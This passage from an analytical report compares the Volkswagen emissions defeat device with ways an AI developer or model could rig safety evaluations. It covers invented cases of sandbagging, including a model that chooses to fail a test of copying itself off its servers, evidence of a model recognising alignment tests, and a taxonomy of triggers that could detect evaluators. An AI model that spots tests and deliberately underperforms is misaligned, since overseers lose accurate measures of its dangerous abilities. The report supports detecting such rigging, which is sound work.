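# Developer-inserted defeat devices and the integrity of third-party AI evaluations

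## Third-party AI evaluations and why a developer might want a low score

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model by a body outside the company that built it. Companies and governments use the results to decide what protections a model needs before release and who may use it. Those decisions are sound only if the model behaves the same way during testing as it later does for users, and a developer can make it behave differently. A defeat device, a term from the car industry, is a concealed mechanism that detects test conditions and changes behaviour so that the test gives a favourable but misleading result. Volkswagen put one in millions of diesel cars. For an AI model, the favourable result is often a low score, because a model that fails a test of its skill at breaking into computer networks looks safe to release.

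### Models, weights and access

The models are mostly large language models, programs that take in and produce text and increasingly act through other software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers, at first using an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples. It costs little compared with the original training and can change one narrow behaviour or many. Nobody can yet work out a model's abilities by reading its weights, as a programmer reads source code, so people have to test a model to find out what it can do.

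Most outsiders never get access to a model's weights. The developer keeps them on its own computers and sells access to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text and receive the model's reply. An evaluator who works this way has black-box access, meaning they can see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. Everything the evaluator sees has passed through systems that the developer runs. Weight access, also called white-box access, is permission to inspect, run or further train the weights.

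Most evaluators don't get even a special API arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of frontier models, the most capable ones, rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant more access do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

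### From task set to threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, and a high score triggers safeguards or restrictions. Testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute covers cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025).

The evaluator first writes tasks with checkable outcomes, such as taking over a machine on a simulated company network. It then connects the model to a harness, software that supplies tools, tracks progress and lets the model retry after a mistake. The model attempts the tasks within a limit usually counted in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The score is the share of tasks it completes successfully, which the evaluator or developer compares with a threshold. The threshold often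 comes from the developer's own safety policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model scores above the threshold, it may need stronger safeguards or tighter security around its weights, and the developer may delay its release or limit it to fewer people.

A high score shows that a model can do a task, but a low score shows only that it did not do it with that harness, those prompts and that budget. Elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance, can change the result a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. When the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the largest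 budget they tried. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness preserved relevant context during long runs. OpenAI advises calling a score of this kind a lower-bound estimate, not a ceiling.

In symbols, write s(M, e) for the score of model M under setup e, and C(M) for the highest score that any setup within a realistic attacker's means would reach. The evaluator measures s(M, e₀) for the one setup it used, and knows only that s(M, e₀) ≤ C(M). With a threshold T, the dangerous case is

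s(M, e₀) < T ≤ C(M)

which describes a model that passes as harmless and is not. An evaluator's inexperience can put a model there. So can a developer's design, and the score looks the same either way.

There is no agreed rule for how hard evaluators should try to elicit a model's best performance before treating s as C. The strictest standard is the best performance that any currently known technique can elicit. A more practical one is what a well-resourced actor could achieve in a fixed period. An early version of Anthropic's policy set the standard at what extra training could elicit for less than 1% of the original training cost.

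The inequality also assumes that the successes are real. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete at a given reliability, based on the time the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes exploited shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Errors that understate a model's ability are just as common. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request on a test is scored as if it were unable to carry it out.

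### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

METR and Apollo Research, a London group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, are private organisations that test what a developer lets them test. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given both access to its models' reasoning traces, the records of intermediate reasoning during a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is in much the same position, although it is part of the British government. It has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as dependent on the laboratories' goodwill. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). In August the AI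 minister defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). Early in December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, said independent researchers should get access to advanced models before their commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then rejected mandatory testing, arguing that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to models that American and Chinese companies develop (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

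In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, also works by agreement with developers. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, and every major American frontier laboratory takes part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes give CAISI a version with weakened guardrails so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. This is good elicitation, but it means that even when a developer is honest, evaluators may be testing something other than the product.

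In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate American scheme. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and a model that meets the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before it releases the model to a first group of "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had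 not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Only the European Union can compel access. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can obtain access for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for an API, source code, weights, or any access the company's own employees have. Providers may not attach technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can have them switch off logging of what it does with the model.

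These powers are for investigations, though, and don't require every model to pass a test before release. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation when a provider's documents are insufficient to judge its compliance, or when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk. Routine outside testing comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that signs must have independent external evaluators test its model. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory is exempt if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

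In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US requirement for independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement doesn't take effect until 1 January 2028, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an audit of a company's compliance, which is different from measuring what its models can do.

### Sandbagging and its two sources

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation. Someone or something must cause the poor performance for an expected benefit, not by accident, and the score must fall well below the model's actual capability, C(M) as defined above. The term applies to tests of what a model can do, not tests of what it would choose to do. A model that pretends to be better behaved than it is may be more dangerous than one that hides a skill, but it is not sandbagging, because it is overperforming on the test.

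The strategy can come from the developer or from the model. Developer sandbagging is a form of misuse by a company, while model sandbagging is a failure of the company's control over its model. A set of invented cases from 2024, about a company called WordMill and its language models, illustrates the difference.

WordMill learns from private tests that its model Mill-1 is much better than people at changing minds on political questions. Its stakeholders want the model released, which requires passing the EU AI Office's evaluations. WordMill knows which persuasion benchmark the office uses and fine-tunes Mill-1 to do badly on it. The model scores under the threshold and is released. Within weeks, political parties are using Mill-1 to persuade voters on a large scale, and companies are using it to raise sales. This is developer sandbagging because the company made the model score below its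 real ability on a capability test for its own benefit.

The example slightly overstates the law, since the real AI Office has no fixed suite of tests that every model must pass before launch. But the scheme required only that WordMill know the test in advance and be able to fine-tune its own model, and every developer can fine-tune its own model. If the fine-tuning suppressed answers to the known questions but left the model's persuasive skill intact, the scheme would fail against an evaluator who wrote new persuasion tasks.

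In the other cases, the low score has different causes. Mill-2 has acquired goals that its developer never intended, and it chooses on its own to make mistakes on a test of whether it could copy itself off the company's servers. WordMill has trained Mill-3 to value profit, and the model's training data include statements that evaluations are expensive and that models must stay under certain thresholds. Mill-3 infers that a low score serves its goals. This is model sandbagging. Whether it is also developer sandbagging depends on what WordMill believed it was doing, which an outsider would struggle to prove. With Mill-4, transcripts of weaker models taking a well-known exam are accidentally included in the training data, and the model learns their wrong answers. This is not sandbagging, because nobody intended the low score.

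Evaluators already look for models that choose to underperform. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a context in which high scores might lead its developer to remove the capability or block deployment. The model still scored 100% on two question sets and 99.6% on a third task. However, its reasoning traces showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. OpenAI reports this under sandbagging "by a model or system", in a list of hazards that also includes refusals, contaminated test questions and broken tasks, but not a developer who wants a low score. Apollo's result is not evidence for or against sandbagging by a developer, because a company can train a model to fail without the model having any motive to do so.

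### What the developer stands to gain and lose

A high danger score costs a developer money, because safeguards take work to build and annoy paying customers, and a government review can delay a release by up to 30 days. The consequences may become heavier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. The bill is not law, but a white paper behind the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that the US government has already shown it can order a powerful model out of service. In Europe, developers also have a reason to want a new model to score like an approved predecessor, because comparable benchmark performance is part of the case for the "similarly safe" exemption, which may let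 the model avoid outside evaluation altogether.

Customers choose models for their ability at programming, research and office work, so a developer cannot submit a model that does poorly at everything. It would instead be tempted to make the model underperform selectively, for example by failing questions about pathogens while doing well on ordinary biology. Selective failure is harder to disguise in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. A competent evaluator would be suspicious of a model that writes excellent software but cannot attack any. Customers, including defenders, also pay for cyber ability, which weakens the motive to hide it.

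A developer that cheats also risks getting caught. If B is what it gains from a false low score, p the probability of exposure and L the loss that follows, cheating is worthwhile when B > pL. The legal part of L is modest for a large company. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales, so with a one-in-ten chance of exposure the expected fine is roughly one day's sales. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's power to keep a model off the market, which the European Commission can use as an urgent interim measure, is probably a stronger deterrent than either fine. The reaction of customers and of the laboratory's own staff might be too. Fine-tuning a model to fail takes people and computing time, and it leaves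 records. A developer also wants to know what its model can really do, and the results of a private test like WordMill's would be the evidence an investigator most wanted to find.

Where testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a test can decline it or negotiate a narrower one, so it doesn't need to risk rigging it. It may still prefer a clean result to a conspicuous refusal. Compulsory testing with real consequences removes the lawful ways of avoiding a bad result, which increases the incentive to rig the test unlawfully. Giving evaluators legal powers therefore makes it more important to raise p, the likelihood that they would notice a rigged test.

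## How emissions defeat devices worked and were caught

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model, it must show that the exhaust meets legal limits. The test traditionally uses a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Since the 1970s, several manufacturers have sold vehicles that run cleaner during the test than on the road. Volkswagen's diesels are the best documented case, because researchers reverse-engineered the software and the company agreed to a detailed statement of facts when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017.

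### The legal definition

American regulations define an auxiliary emission control device as any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear or any other parameter to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate part of the emission control system. Most cars have them, and as Scientific American explained when the scandal broke, they are not illegal in themselves. An engine may need more power to climb a steep hill, for example. An auxiliary device becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective under conditions reasonably expected in normal use.

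There are four exceptions. The first three apply when the official test already substantially includes those conditions, when the device is necessary to protect the vehicle against damage or accident, and when the device does no more than the engine needs to start. The fourth is for emergency vehicles, which must not lose power on a call because a filter is full.

Article 3(10) of the European Union's Regulation 715/2007 has nearly the same definition, and Article 5(2) bans defeat devices with the same exceptions, apart from the one for emergency vehicles. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive or a device that recognises a test, so a switch that turns down the exhaust treatment in cool weather can qualify. The term has a broader meaning in these laws than it does when applied to AI models.

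The U.S. and EU systems differed much more in enforcement, according to *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016). In the United States, a manufacturer had to list every auxiliary device for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and explain what it sensed and why it was not a defeat device. The EPA could reject the justification and refuse to certify the car, and it could seek civil penalties of up to $37,500 per vehicle. The European rules set out no procedure for disclosing a device or claiming an exception, and left penalties to the member states. By January 2016, only 18 of the 28 member states had given the European Commission even cursory information about their penalties.

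After admitting to defeat devices in America, Volkswagen told a British parliamentary committee that European law didn't require manufacturers to declare software or forbid a car from recognising a test. It also argued that exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds exhaust back into the engine, was not part of the emission control system. Most of the affected European cars relied mainly on this recirculation to control nitrogen oxides, so the argument would have exempted the system that the software altered.

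### Cases before Volkswagen

In 1973 the EPA ordered Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota to stop using switches that disabled pollution controls at low temperatures. The companies complied but denied that the switches were defeat devices. Volkswagen had failed to disclose two temperature-sensing switches of its own. It paid $120,000 to settle the matter without admitting wrongdoing. When it disclosed the switches in its application for the 1974 model year, the EPA rejected them and Volkswagen removed them.

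Engine computers made more elaborate devices possible. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning or heating was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions to almost three times the limit. The EPA tested cars with both systems off, so its tests missed the increase. General Motors said that whether it had broken the rules was "a matter of interpretation," but it paid an $11 million fine and had to recall 470,000 cars.

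In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties and to spend more than $1 billion correcting the problem. Their engines kept pollution controls on during a 20-minute laboratory test but turned them off when a truck was cruising on the highway. The truck could then emit three times the permitted nitrogen oxides. As part of the settlements, the manufacturers hired West Virginia University to propose a mobile system for measuring emissions on the road. Fifteen years later, engineers at the same university used similar equipment to expose Volkswagen's diesels.

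### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides applied in full from the 2007 model year. In a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that its engine development supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel that met the limits and attracted enough customers. From 2006, they had software developed to cheat the emissions test instead.

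Each way of reducing nitrogen oxides had a drawback. Exhaust gas recirculation produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. New York's attorney general alleged that under normal use Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles, when the company needed it to last 120,000. A lean NOx trap stores nitrogen oxides in a catalyst, but the engine has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clean it. Selective catalytic reduction works better but uses up urea solution from a tank that the owner has to refill.

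*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed public account of the software. The researchers studied the engine control unit, a computer that reads the sensors and adjusts the fuel injectors and valves many times a second. Bosch built the unit and wrote its code, and Volkswagen set the numerical parameters for each car model. The researchers worked from the program itself and from Bosch documents that car tuners had circulated online.

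A defeat device has one part that monitors for a test and another that modifies the engine. Volkswagen's monitor was a block of code with the innocuous name "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the code checked that coolant, fuel and oil temperatures were between −50 and 140 °C and that air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals. Almost any start at ordinary altitude meets these conditions, so a car normally started in test mode.

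The software then checked for signs that the car was not in a test. Early versions used simple limits on measures such as the number of engine revolutions or the time since the driver first pressed the accelerator past a set point. From about May 2007, the code also compared the distance the car had covered with the distance it would have covered in an official test. This was easy to program because regulators publish the speed for every second of the test so that any laboratory can repeat it. The American city test, called FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km.

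For each test i, the manufacturer stored a lower curve Lᵢ(t) and an upper curve Uᵢ(t). If d(t) is the distance covered by time t, the car could remain in test mode at time T only if, for at least one i,

Lᵢ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ Uᵢ(t) for every t ≤ T

A car that left the band for one test could still be following another, so the software switched to road mode only after the car had left every band at least once. The number of bands grew from five in 2007 to seven in 2009.

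This design errs only by mistaking road driving for a test, which makes the car run cleanly for a while and draws no complaints. The opposite mistake would make the car fail the test, so the software treats every drive as a test until it detects otherwise.

The result was a single variable, set to one for a test and zero for the road. Other parts of the program used it to choose between two sets of parameters. Contag and colleagues traced its effect on how much fuel was injected and how much exhaust gas was recirculated. In documents from 2005 the variable affected little besides injection, but by 2009 it affected about a dozen subsystems, including the particle filter.

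On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Owners gained comparatively little in acceleration and fuel economy. In October 2015, *Consumer Reports* disconnected the rear wheel sensors on two Jettas so that the engine computer would receive the same signals on a track as on rollers. In what the testers presumed was test mode, the 2011 car took 10.5 seconds to reach 60 mph instead of 9.9, and its fuel economy fell from 50 to 46 miles per gallon. The 2015 car was a tenth of a second slower and got 3 fewer miles per gallon.

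### Searching the code for other devices

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to find the same kind of device automatically. It searched each firmware image (a copy of the software installed in the engine computer) for code that looked up two curves at the same point in time and checked whether a third value lay between them. It then compared the curves with known emissions tests. CurveDiff flagged 406 of the 926 images it searched as containing a potential defeat device.

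A flagged image contains code that could recognise a test, but this doesn't by itself prove that the code cheated. In at least 268 of the 406 flagged images, the test variable could affect exhaust gas recirculation, and in 247 of those the stored parameters made it do so. These are counts of software versions, and one car model might have several, so they don't give the share of cars affected.

CurveDiff could also find only the kind of defeat device it was designed to look for. The diesel Fiat 500X used the same Bosch computer, but the researchers found no test curves in it. Reading the documents by hand, they found two sets of rules for cleaning the car's NOx trap, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules stopped applying 1,600 seconds after the engine started, or once it had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. Official tests are short enough to finish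 before then, so the software didn't need to recognise them. A week before a German environmental group accused the 500X of exceeding the limits, Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. Strictly, a timer doesn't detect laboratory conditions, but it separates tests from most long journeys just as well.

### The road tests in California

The study that exposed Volkswagen was not designed to detect fraud, and "serendipity played a major role", according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that European diesels emitted four to seven times the legal limit on certain road routes. It expected American diesels to do better because American limits were stricter, and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. West Virginia University proposed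 a budget of about $194,000 for the study and received about $69,000.

The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They rented the Jetta and the BMW from two agencies and got the Passat from a private owner. None showed a fault code. Each car carried a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers connected to the exhaust pipe, over routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) identified the cars only as A, B and C.

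The table gives average nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the American limit of 0.043 in brackets.

| Test | Jetta (A) | Passat (B) | BMW X5 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles highway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Los Angeles city | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Mount Baldy, uphill and downhill | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| San Diego city | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | not driven |
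| San Francisco city | not driven | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |

The Los Angeles city route provides the most informative comparison because it follows, with small changes, the streets whose traffic was the model for the official American test. The Passat easily met the limit on rollers in the laboratory, but on this route it emitted 19 times as much as the law allowed. The laboratory result included a cold start, which normally increases emissions, while the road tests all began with a warm engine.

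The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. To check the portable equipment, the team ran it alongside laboratory instruments at a test centre of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. The two sets of nitrogen oxide readings agreed to within about 10% across the test phases, so measurement error could not explain a factor of 19.

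Thompson and colleagues had established a large gap between laboratory and road emissions in cars with no detectable fault, but this did not prove deception. The BMW also emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain route, and they suggested ordinary explanations for the Passat's emissions, such as a catalyst that was too small or injecting less urea so that owners would refill the tank less often. They also cautioned against drawing conclusions about other cars from a sample of three.

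### From anomaly to admission

CARB and the EPA began investigating after the results came out in May 2014. According to the EPA, Volkswagen spent the following year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 the company recalled cars for a software update that it said would fix them. CARB tested the updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, found only a small improvement, and kept varying its tests to find out why. None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results.

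While CARB was investigating, the software became better at distinguishing tests from ordinary driving. Contag and colleagues found that Passat firmware from December 2014 had started to check the angle of the steering wheel, which doesn't need to be turned during a dynamometer test.

The regulators then made clear they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the emissions. Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a defeat device in early September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board announced the violations on 18 September in a joint statement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had similar software, more than 8 million of them in Europe.

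In November the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing a second device, in larger 3.0-litre engines, which kept emissions low for about as long as the FTP-75 test lasted and then changed the engine settings. Volkswagen at first denied that this was a defeat device, though it accepted that it should have disclosed the software. Later that month it told the EPA that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device.

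### Penalties, prosecutions and court rulings

In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over the smaller engines it sold in America, according to the EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* (2017). Most of this was for buying back or repairing cars. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and accept an outside monitor (the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The felonies were conspiracy, using false statements to import cars, and obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents. By June 2020 the scandal had cost the company $33.3 billion.

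American courts sent two employees to prison. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, one of the company's two witnesses before the British parliamentary committee, received seven years. American prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018. His trial in Germany began in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health. In May 2025, almost ten years after the company's admission, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

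The EU's Court of Justice gradually closed the legal loopholes that Volkswagen had relied on. In December 2020 it held that exhaust gas recirculation is part of the emission control system, and that a manufacturer may justify a defeat device as engine protection only if it prevents sudden and immediate damage, not ordinary wear and clogging. In July 2022 it ruled that the software Volkswagen had installed to replace its original device could also be an unlawful defeat device, because the recirculation system worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. In March 2023 it allowed buyers to seek compensation even where a manufacturer had only been negligent.

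The engine-protection exception mattered well beyond Volkswagen. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to a University of Michigan account, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times that limit. Most of their makers had not hidden the devices but claimed they were exempt. The legal distinction made little difference to people breathing the exhaust, though these cars were not all equivalent to Volkswagen's.

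American regulators found other cases. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, applied the West Virginia method to five Jeep and Ram vehicles made by Fiat Chrysler. The company settled American allegations of cheating in January 2019, and its American subsidiary later pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy. Cummins, already a party to the 1998 settlements, agreed at the end of 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over engines in Ram pickup trucks. The Justice Department loosened one part of enforcement in January 2026, when it said it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with onboard diagnostic devices. That policy is aimed at people who modify vehicles after sale.

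### Changes to testing

American regulators were already testing cars after they had gone on sale. The ICCT (2015) counted about 2,000 such tests, on cars that had been driven roughly 16,000 or 80,000 km. But these tests also took place on rollers and followed a known schedule, so they could not catch a device that recognised the schedule. In the late 1990s, EPA engineers had built a system for measuring emissions on the road, but the project ended in 2001.

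A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add defeat-device screening to its checks. It could now test any car under any driving conditions reasonably expected in normal use, and officials declined to say in advance what the extra tests would be. Hidden probes for AI models also depend on not disclosing the tests in advance.

From September 2017 the EU required new diesel models to pass an emissions test in ordinary traffic, with portable measuring equipment on board. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and from 2020 the EU lowered this to 1.43 times for new models. Since 2016 manufacturers have also had to disclose and justify their auxiliary emission strategies when they apply for approval. A law in force since September 2020 lets the European Commission test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000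 per vehicle.

An on-road emissions test has no fixed speed curve for software to match, but it is limited to certain conditions, including a range of temperatures and altitudes, and a manufacturer can let the emissions controls weaken outside them. *Catching defeat devices* (ICCT, 2019) therefore proposed a seven-step method for outsiders to look for suspicious changes in a car's behaviour, and tried it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

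Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, have found much less nitrogen oxide from diesel models approved under the road test than from earlier ones. This is good evidence because the drivers don't know a measurement is coming and the cars' software has no test to detect. The improvement came from tighter limits and better catalysts as well as the new test, and it didn't reduce emissions from cars already sold. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimated in 2025 that excess diesel pollution had caused about 124,000 early deaths in the EU and Britain, and that 81,000 more would follow unless governments dealt with the older cars.

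### What made detection possible

The engineers in California measured nitrogen oxides per kilometre, a physical quantity that means the same thing on test rollers and on the road. The law sets a limit in that unit, and a second instrument can check the first. The engineers could therefore see that something was wrong without understanding the software, but AI evaluators have no comparable unit for dangerous capability.

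The team could also get cars without asking Volkswagen, so the company could not choose or prepare the ones they tested. Contag and colleagues similarly got much of the code from a website that Volkswagen ran for repair shops. An AI developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers never has to release the model itself to outsiders.

Measurements alone did not make Volkswagen confess, however. Europe had them first, when the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published high road emissions from diesels in 2011. In 2013 the centre warned that modern cars could detect a laboratory test and that this might enable defeat devices. In October 2014 the ICCT told the British transport department that diesel cars had a "real world nitrogen oxides compliance issue". European authorities could not agree on who should act. In America, Volkswagen could keep offering explanations as long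 as it could sell cars, and it confessed when two regulators were ready to withhold approval of the next year's models.

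## What counts as a defeat device in an AI system

Car law has defined defeat devices for about fifty years. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, finds no equivalent definition in the EU AI Act or the main American risk framework, and proposes one. The paper reports no new experiments. It argues that several problems researchers had studied separately, including sandbagging and backdoors, share the structure of Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software.

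### Three conditions

Ferrara compares how a model M behaves on two collections of inputs: those it receives in an evaluation and those it receives from users after release. The symbol φ stands for the evaluation's stated criterion for passing. M has a defeat device if some measurable property of the input, π, meets these conditions:

- **Discriminator:** P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π). The property is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common.
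- **Concealed swap:** M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0). The model's outputs differ systematically depending on whether the property is present, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
- **Gap:** E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0. On average, the model does better on the stated criterion in tests than in use, by at least a margin Δ.

The property doesn't have to identify a test as such. The timer in the Fiat 500X would qualify.

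### Why a low score is the favourable one

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 100 hacking tasks. Users can get a new model to complete 70% of them, but it completes only 30% when the request comes from the evaluator's account. Putting these scores directly into the gap condition gives a negative number, 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so the model appears to have no defeat device.

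To avoid the safeguards, the developer needs a result below 50%, so the criterion φ should be based on that threshold rather than on the score itself. It should equal 1 when a run of 100 tasks comes out below 50% and 0 otherwise. A model with a 30% success rate will almost always come out below 50%, and a model with a 70% success rate almost never will, so the gap is very close to 1, the largest it can be.

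Ferrara separates this stated criterion from the intended one, which is to measure accurately what the model can do. The hacking model satisfies the stated criterion and makes the measurement wrong by 40 points. Volkswagen's cars similarly met the laboratory limit while making the emissions measurement wrong.

When φ is pass or fail, whether a mechanism counts as a defeat device depends partly on where the evaluator puts the pass mark. A developer that lowers its model's score from 90% to 70% still has to add the safeguards, and one that lowers it from 45% to 30% would have avoided them anyway. Neither has a gap, although both have deceived the evaluator. Both might have one if the regulator used a graded scale that required more safeguards at each step.

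### Holding the task fixed

Read literally, the definition also covers models that have no defeat device. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on long tasks that involve breaking into company networks, while users mostly want help with short scripts. Prompts that describe a company network are then more common in the test than in ordinary use. The model responds differently to these prompts, as it should, and nobody has declared this difference. It succeeds on 30% of the evaluator's tasks and 70% of the users' tasks. All three conditions are met, but only because the evaluator's tasks were harder.

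Ferrara tries to exclude such cases as "incidental distribution shift", on the grounds that no property of the input causes the change in behaviour. But difficulty is a property of the input, and it usually comes with others that are easy to measure. A better solution is to compare the same tasks with and without the suspected trigger. If s(M, t, π) is the model's success rate on task t, and π = 1 marks the test condition, the requirement becomes

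average over t of [ s(M, t, π = 0) − s(M, t, π = 1) ] ≥ Δ

The honest model scores 30% on the hard tasks whoever sends them, so the difference is zero. The rigged model scores 30% when the tasks come from the evaluator's account and 70% when they come from an ordinary one. Ferrara's proposed detection method holds the task constant, so this amendment seems consistent with the definition's purpose.

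Even then, Δ has to be larger than normal variation. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, two runs will differ by ten points or more about 18% of the time by luck alone. The comparison is also hard when the task itself is the trigger. WordMill, the invented company, fine-tuned its model to fail a particular persuasion benchmark, so an evaluator could not ask the same questions without setting off the device. The evaluator would have to write new questions of equal difficulty, and WordMill could dispute that they were equally difficult.

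### Triggers, changes and origins

Ferrara classifies defeat devices by what triggers them, how behaviour changes and where the mechanism came from. There are five kinds of trigger. The uses in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Trigger | What it responds to | How a developer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pattern | Wording or layout | Fail multiple-choice questions about pathogens |
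| Metadata | API endpoint, request header, system prompt | Send an evaluator's account to a weaker model |
| Actor identity | Clues about who is writing | Do worse for anyone who sounds like a safety researcher |
| Distribution fingerprint | Resemblance to known material | Fail questions similar to a published benchmark |
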